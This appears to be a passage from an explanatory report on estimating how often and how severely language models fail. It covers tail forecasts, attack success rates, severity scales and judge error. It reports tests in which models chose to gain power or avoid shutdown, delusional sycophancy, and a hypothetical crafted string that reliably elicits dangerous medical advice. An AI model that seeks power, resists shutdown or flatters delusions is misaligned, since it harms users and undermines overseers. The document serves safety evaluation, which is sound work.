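log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n should score above the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so solving for ψ gives the forecast:

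ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

They then convert the score back into an elicitation probability, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Therefore, −log Q(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), and each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, which is below 1.

Suppose that the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. In base ten, −log Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Extending the line gives:

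| Number of queries n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

If a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds none with more than a 0.01% chance of failure, they should expect the worst of a million queries to fail about one time in 15.

### How accurate the forecasts were

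Jones and colleagues tested this on four Anthropic models, with queries that another model had written to elicit dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method is therefore usually close but can sometimes be very wrong. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

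For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The line tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error, but it still underestimated it 34% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling answers. That probability leaves out answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test with sampled answers, many, but not all, of the highest elicitation probabilities still roughly followed the expected line. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence's probability with their own estimates.

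The method also worked on queries that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked each assistant multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to gain power or avoid being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the normal distribution. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in practice.

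Safety training doesn't necessarily make these forecasts more reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail doesn't change, so the forecast may still underestimate the worst case. The paper's method instead fine-tunes the model to make its tail risk easier to forecast.

### Forecasts and optimized attacks

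A developer could instead use an attack to look for the worst query directly. Jones and colleagues argue that an optimized attack may raise a false alarm by finding a failure so rare that it would never occur in practice. They argue that it may also miss a common failure because it changes the wrong part of the input or stops before reaching the worst case. Forecasts also rest on assumptions, so they don't conclude that forecasts should replace attacks. They suggest that developers could make better decisions by weighing the two sets of assumptions against each other.

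Forecasts can also make attacks more efficient. Jones and colleagues considered a red team that could spend a fixed budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. Choosing by forecast identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

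### When deployment queries differ from test queries

The forecasts depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast, but their experiment couldn't test this assumption either. They took 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings each and randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the test set and 70% to the deployment set, so both sets had the same distribution. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request landed in the deployment set was 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500, so nearly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the test set with different wording. The accurate forecast shows that the statistical method works when the assumption holds, but not that it would work on new kinds of requests.

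An adaptive attacker can break the assumption without inventing a new query. Suppose the forecast in the table is correct and one query in a million has a 6.5% chance of causing a failure. In a million ordinary queries, we would expect 0.065 failures from it. If attackers found that query and shared it until it made up 1% of traffic, we would expect about 650. A forecast of the number of failures could therefore be far too low, even if the forecast for the worst query was still right.

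An attacker who writes a new kind of query can also make the forecast of the worst query wrong. The ten highest scores in the test provide no information about queries the test distribution could never produce. Testing more queries from the same distribution would make the fitted line more precise but would not solve this problem.

The distribution of queries can also shift without an attacker. If ordinary rewording can change a request's elicitation probability 10,000-fold, a change in how people phrase their questions might also affect how often a model fails. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays old conversations, so it can't account for such a shift either.

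Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would help most when use changes gradually. If someone discovered a query that made the model fail every time, it would not be measured until that person had used it.

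## Telling how bad failures are from how often they happen

An estimate that a model fails once in a billion queries does not measure how much harm the failure would do. The probability depends on the reference distribution and the harm depends on the scale of loss, so one can change without the other. If twice as many transplant patients used the medicine assistant, it would give dangerous advice about twice as often, but each dangerous answer would do the same harm. If the drugs were ten times more toxic, each dangerous answer would do more harm, but such answers would be no more common.

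In a particular system, the more severe failures may still be rarer, because developers tend to fix the worst ones first. But an evaluator has to check this, and neither a failure probability nor an attack success rate measures severity.

### Two assistants

Suppose a second medicine assistant fails on 2% of routine questions and 0.1% of unusual ones. As before, a failure has a loss of 1 on a routine question and 10,000 on an unusual one.

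| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on routine questions | 1% | 2% |
| Failures on unusual questions | 1% | 0.1% |
| Error rate | 1% | 2% |
| Severe failures per million queries | 10 | 1 |
| Mean loss per query | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Mean loss per failure | 11 | 1.5 |

The second assistant's mean loss is 0.01998 × 1 + 0.000001 × 10,000, or about 0.03. It makes twice as many errors as the first assistant but does about a quarter of the harm. An evaluator who tried 1,000 random queries on each would expect ten failures from the first and twenty from the second, probably none of them severe, and would choose the first, even though it does more harm.

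An attack success rate wouldn't correct the mistake. It is the share of starting questions for which the attacker found any failure, so wrong advice about taking a tablet with food counts as much as advice to take a fatal dose. Even if the attacker counted only dangerous advice, the rate would still treat all dangerous advice as equally bad.

Software engineers distinguish reliability, the probability of running without failure for a stated time in a stated environment, from safety, which concerns failures that cause unacceptable harm. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it fails often but always harmlessly. Assessing reliability and assessing safety require the same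 statistics only when every failure is catastrophic.

### What an evaluation has to report

Let L be the loss on a random query from the reference distribution, and suppose that only failures cause losses. To separate frequency from severity, an evaluation should report three things:

- the failure probability, P(failure)
- the distribution of loss given failure, P(L ≥ t | failure) for each loss t
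- the exceedance curve, P(L ≥ t) for each loss t

For any t above zero, the exceedance curve is the product of the other two:

P(L ≥ t) = P(failure) × P(L ≥ t | failure)

The first assistant's curve is at 1% for losses up to 1 and at 0.001% from there up to 10,000. The second assistant's curve starts higher, at 2%, and ends lower, at 0.0001%. The area under each curve is the mean loss, which for the first assistant is 0.01 × 1 + 0.00001 × 9,999, or about 0.11.

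Each summary leaves something out. The failure probability doesn't include how much harm a failure causes. The distribution of loss given failure could be identical for a system that fails every hour and one that fails once a century. A mean loss of 0.11 per query could come from a loss of 1 on every ninth query or a loss of 10,000 on one query in 91,000. A single point on the exceedance curve, such as the probability of a loss of at least 10,000, would stay the same if each of those losses were a million.

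Even the whole curve doesn't show who bears the risk. In the example, patients with unusual questions face all of the severe failures. The curve also omits failures that cause no loss, such as two aircraft flying too close without anyone being hurt, which is one reason to report the failure probability separately. It doesn't cover the crafted string either, because that string has zero probability under the reference distribution.

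### Driverless cars and injury levels

Road safety statistics already separate crashes by severity. Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars, which had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It compares these rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
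| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two injury rates are points on an exceedance curve. They also allow a rough comparison of how often injury crashes are serious. Waymo's percentages and totals imply about 183 injury crashes, three of them serious, compared with about 1,024 injury crashes and 58 serious ones for human drivers over the same distance. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were therefore serious, compared with 5.7% for human drivers.

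The lower frequency is much better established than the lower severity. With only three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from less than one to nearly nine. Nine would still be far below 58, but it would raise Waymo's serious share to almost 5%, close to the human figure. The human share is also uncertain, because Waymo raised the benchmark for all injury crashes to allow for unreported ones but did not raise the one for serious crashes.

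A count of all crashes would have been much less informative. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, examined 736 crashes of vehicles driving themselves. The institute estimated that only 22% were serious enough to appear in police records. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

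TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes that police would record per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% for injuries and 95% for serious injuries. The three figures are consistent with an advantage that grows with severity, but the institute's study covered only about 50 million miles, so they shouldn't be treated as a single trend.

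Waymo's figures include crashes that other drivers caused, so they measure harm on the road rather than failures of the software. They also depend on where the cars drive, which is only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's highest severity category combines incapacitating injuries with deaths. If a fleet drove 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its fatal crash rate would still be 1.1 per 100 million miles.

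### Exceedance probabilities for long responses

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a method called RareTrap to measure part of an exceedance curve for language models. One behaviour they studied was over-generation, in which a model writes an extremely long response. Length is a convenient measure of severity because each extra token uses more of the operator's computing time.

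RareTrap builds its own reference distribution. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 points in the token embedding space of a small "surrogate" model. The token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt, which the tested model then answers. RareTrap applies multilevel splitting to the length of the responses, using 1,000 responses at each stage, until enough of them reach 20,000 tokens.

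Since each stage keeps the longest tenth of the responses, the length thresholds from a single run trace out the curve. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they were:

| Length of response | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| At least 878 tokens | 10% |
| At least 1,719 tokens | 1% |
| At least 8,118 tokens | 0.1% |
| At least 20,000 tokens | 0.03% |

This took 3,700 queries. Random sampling would have produced about one response of 20,000 tokens in the same number. On prompts from the same surrogate, GPT-5.4 reached that length 1.3% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases it used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Across ten open-weight models, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which was tested on 200 prompts.

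The over-generation rate depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B over-generated on 54.5% of prompts built from its own token space, but on only 0.93% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are controlled reference measures, "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". The prompts are also far from ordinary use, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of them with a safety filter.

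The estimates are fairly rough. An exceedance curve can't rise, because every response of at least 100,000 tokens also has at least 20,000. But when Eshra and colleagues raised the threshold for four combinations of model and surrogate, two of the estimates went up. For Qwen3-14B, the probability rose from 0.39% at 20,000 tokens to 0.76% at 32,768, and for Nemotron-Nano-9B it rose from 0.93% at 20,000 to 1.5% at 100,000. Sampling error or some difference between the runs must explain this, so a twofold difference between two models may mean nothing. In four comparisons with random sampling, the average RareTrap estimates were within the expected range, and the researchers claim accuracy only for probabilities of the size tested in those comparisons.

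For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, raising the threshold from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens lowered the probability that a response would exceed it only from 16% to 11.5%. A response that fails to stop tends to continue until it reaches the operator's limit. Lowering that limit could therefore make the worst responses much shorter, even though runaway responses would be just as common.

### Cut-offs on a severity score

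Most misbehaviour has no natural unit like tokens, so evaluators rely on a judge's score. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that generates tests for a behaviour the researcher chooses, such as delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's delusions. A language model writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour and plays the user in each. A judge then scores every transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or above.

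Imagine three models with 100 transcripts each:

| Scores | Share at 7 or above | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 at 1, 10 at 7 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 90 at 1, 10 at 10 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 100 at 6 | 0% | 6.0 |

The cut-off makes the first two models look the same, although the second model's bad transcripts have the highest possible score. The third model looks perfect, although it shows the behaviour to a moderate degree in every conversation. The average shows the third model's problem but barely separates the first two. Bloom keeps all the scores, so an evaluator can publish the share of transcripts at or above each score from 1 to 10, which is an exceedance curve for the judge's scale.

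That curve still wouldn't measure harm, because the score measures how strongly a behaviour appears, not its consequences. A model could score 10 both for wholeheartedly agreeing with a user who claims to talk to a pet by telepathy and for wholeheartedly agreeing with one who has decided to stop taking heart medicine, though the second could do far more harm.

Bloom also does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The model playing the user keeps trying to elicit the behaviour until it succeeds or runs out of turns, and some models are better at this than others. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. This model scored about six points higher than an ordinary one when the other models played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did.

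Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025), in *XGUARD*, use named levels instead of a score. They gave six open models 3,840 prompts asking for extremist content and graded the responses from 0 to 4:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refusal |
| 1 | Ambiguous or suspicious content |
| 2 | Sympathy with extremist views |
| 3 | Propaganda or justification of violence |
| 4 | Recruitment, logistical support or planning of attacks |

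Their "attack severity curve" is a bar chart of how often each model's responses fall into each severity level. Adding up the bars from the most severe level down would give an exceedance curve, though for attack prompts rather than ordinary traffic.

The levels show that a single attack success rate can combine mild and severe failures. Attacks succeeded on 97% of prompts for Gemma and 83% for DeepSeek, with many responses at levels 2 and 3. Abishethvarman and colleagues consider everything up to level 2 to be protected speech in a democracy, so these rates count lawful opinions together with propaganda for violence.

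The success rate is even harder to interpret after further training. The researchers trained the models on examples in which a safety disclaimer replaced every response at levels 3 and 4, while milder responses stayed unchanged. The attack success rate against Llama 2 rose from 58% to 95%. An evaluator would need the severity levels to tell whether the model had become more dangerous or had started giving mild answers where it used to refuse.

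In the published version, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2026) define the levels by how strongly a response endorses extremism. This comes closer to measuring harm than a safe-or-unsafe label does, but a response can help an attacker without endorsing extremism.

### Scores that only give an order

On a severity scale, level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Averaging the levels treats them as amounts, so the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose a judge scores two medicine assistants, giving 1 for a mild failure, 4 for a severe one and 0 otherwise. The first averages 0.010 and the second 0.020, so the second seems twice as bad. But if a mild failure causes a loss of 1 and a severe one a loss of 10,000, the second does about a quarter as much harm because it fails severely less often.

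The same problem affects the reward scores that developers use to train chatbots. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that these scores capture which answers people prefer but not how strongly they prefer them.

To draw an exceedance curve over severity levels, we only have to rank the levels. If one system's curve is lower at every level, its mean loss is also lower under any assignment of losses that never gives a worse level a smaller loss. Waymo's crash rates are below the human benchmark both for all injuries and for serious ones, so we can compare Waymo with human drivers without deciding how many minor injuries equal a serious one.

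The medicine assistants' curves cross, so someone has to compare mild and severe failures. But they needn't agree on an exact loss. If a severe failure has a loss of M, the mean losses are equal when:

0.00999 + 0.00001 × M = 0.01998 + 0.000001 × M

This gives M = 1,110, so anyone who considers a severe failure worse than 1,110 mild ones should prefer the second assistant, whether they set the loss at 10,000 or a million.

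Car engineers also use ordered classes. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, they rate each hazard in three ways. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault itself happens. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

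The standard then uses a table to convert the three classes into either a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or a rating that means ordinary quality management is enough. This step loses information again. Level B covers both a hazard that could kill but arises in an uncommon situation (S3, E2, C3) and one that could cause only light or moderate injuries but arises on almost every journey (S1, E4, C3), so an engineer needs the original classes to tell them apart.

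### The same output in different settings

The harm an output does also depends on who receives it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic at work but acceptable in historical research. Likewise, a hospital pharmacist might notice a wrong dose that a patient at home would take.

One answer is to let each operator choose how strict to be. Ding et al. (2026) found that content moderation models that do well at one level of strictness can do much worse at another. Their model, FlexGuard, gives each text a continuous risk score, and the operator sets the cut-off. This works if the order of severity is roughly the same wherever the model is used. If moderators at a workplace and a historical archive disagree about which of two texts is worse, no cut-off on a single score can suit both.

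An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by scoring outcomes in a stated setting instead of scoring isolated sentences. For the medicine assistant, the judge would see the whole conversation, know whether the user is a patient or a pharmacist, and grade the likely harm if that person acted on the answer. A separate controllability rating could record the chance that someone would catch the error in time. The resulting exceedance curve would apply only to that setting, but the reference distribution is already limited in the same way.

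### When the judge is wrong

Even a very accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 answers is a severe failure and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Ten million answers would contain 100 severe failures and produce about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the judge caught every severe failure, only 100 of the 10,100 flagged answers, about 1%, would be severe failures. An evaluator who treated every flagged answer as a severe failure would overstate the failure rate by a factor of about 100.

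Subtracting the expected false alarms rarely helps. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the subtraction would leave 10 extra false alarms per 100,000 answers, ten times the true failure rate. Having people read the flagged answers is safer, and in this example they would read 10,100 answers instead of ten million.

A second judge could cut the work further. If it also had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would flag only about ten of the 10,000 false alarms. But two language models may well misjudge the same answers, so an evaluator would have to measure how often they make the same errors.

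Judges can also confuse one level of severity with another. The first assistant makes 999 mild failures for every severe one. If the judge graded 1% of the mild failures as severe, it would report about 11 severe failures instead of one. The severe end of the curve can therefore depend more on how well the judge grades mild failures than on how many severe ones there are.

Finding the failures a judge misses is harder, because they are among millions of unflagged answers. An evaluator can test the judge on severe failures found by attacks and count how many it recognizes. But the result may not carry over to ordinary failures, because the judge might rely on signs of the attackers' writing, as the injury classifier that Ziegler and colleagues trained seemed to do.

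Existing checks on judges are too small to settle such questions. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking of the transcripts was closest to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But a judge that raised no false alarms on 40 harmless transcripts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when it judged a transcript again, but that doesn't show its scores were right.

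Abishethvarman and colleagues used Llama 3 to detect extremist content, and Llama 3 also had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%. They attribute the low rate to its frequent refusals. Using a different model as the detector could rule out the possibility that Llama 3 was lenient towards its own writing.

Chen and colleagues propose a way to limit harm even when the automated judge is unreliable. The model writes several candidate answers, and the system discards those that the judge scores above a cut-off. If none are left, it declines to answer. To set the cut-off, the researchers have people rate the candidates for a sample of prompts. For each prompt and each possible cut-off, they take the worst human rating among the candidates that would survive. They then estimate a tail measure of these ratings, such as CVaR, and add a margin for sampling error. They choose the highest cut-off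 that keeps this total within a set limit.

With a large enough sample, the true tail risk stays within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, no matter how poorly the machine's scores match people's. Poor scoring therefore leads to more refusals rather than more harm.

The guarantee holds only for prompts from the same distribution as the sample. It also provides little information about very rare failures, since the worst 0.1% of 1,000 prompts is a single prompt. Chen and colleagues count a refusal as harmless, which may be reasonable for toxic language. But most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' medical study were omissions, so a medical assistant that declines to answer could be making a severe error.

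### Using attacks to find failures and a reference distribution to weigh them

Attacks can find severe failures and random sampling can show how common failures are, so an evaluation needs both. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend using Petri, an exploratory tool, to discover misbehaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is across generated scenarios. To estimate the risk in actual use, an evaluator would also have to weight the results by a reference distribution.

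For the first medicine assistant, a combined evaluation could work like this:

1. Define what counts as a failure and describe each level of severity before any testing. If a decision will depend on mean loss, assign the losses now too.
2. State the reference distribution, including whose queries it covers, over what period, and whether the unit is a query or a whole session.
3. Test a random sample. In 100,000 ordinary queries, the assistant should fail about 1,000 times, enough to measure the mild end of the exceedance curve. There is a 37% chance that none of these failures will be severe.
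4. Attack the assistant, with severity as the goal instead of the number of failures. Suppose the attackers discover that it sometimes gives dangerous advice to transplant patients with new prescriptions and that the crafted string always makes it do so.
5. For each severe failure, identify the wider class of inputs it belongs to and count how often that class occurs in ordinary traffic. This doesn't require running the assistant. Here the class is unusual questions, which make up 0.1% of queries.
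6. Test ordinary questions from that class, not the attackers' wording. In 10,000 of them, the assistant should fail severely about 100 times, a rate of 1%.
7. Have people check every answer that the judge grades as severe, along with a random sample of the others.
8. Multiply the failure rate in each class by its share of traffic to obtain the severe end of the exceedance curve.

In this example, the severe failure rate is 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. An estimate based on about 100 failures has a typical error of 10%, and random sampling would need about ten million queries to match that precision. The saving in queries depends on the attackers having found the right class and the evaluator having measured its share of traffic correctly.

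The random sample also limits how common any severe failures that the attackers missed could be. If none of the roughly 99,900 queries outside the class led to a severe failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that such failures make up less than about three in 100,000 queries. This limit is three times the estimated rate for the known class, so most of the remaining uncertainty concerns failures that nobody has found. The evaluator could reduce that uncertainty by testing more random queries, but not by testing more transplant questions.

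The crafted string does not belong on this curve, so the report should list it separately, with its loss, the access an attacker needs and the effort it took to find. The evaluator can still calculate how common it would have to become to matter. Each use causes a loss of 10,000, so the assistant's mean loss would double if the string appeared in about one query in 91,000. An operator with a million queries a day would reach that point at about 11 uses a day, too few to detect by monitoring the overall error rate.
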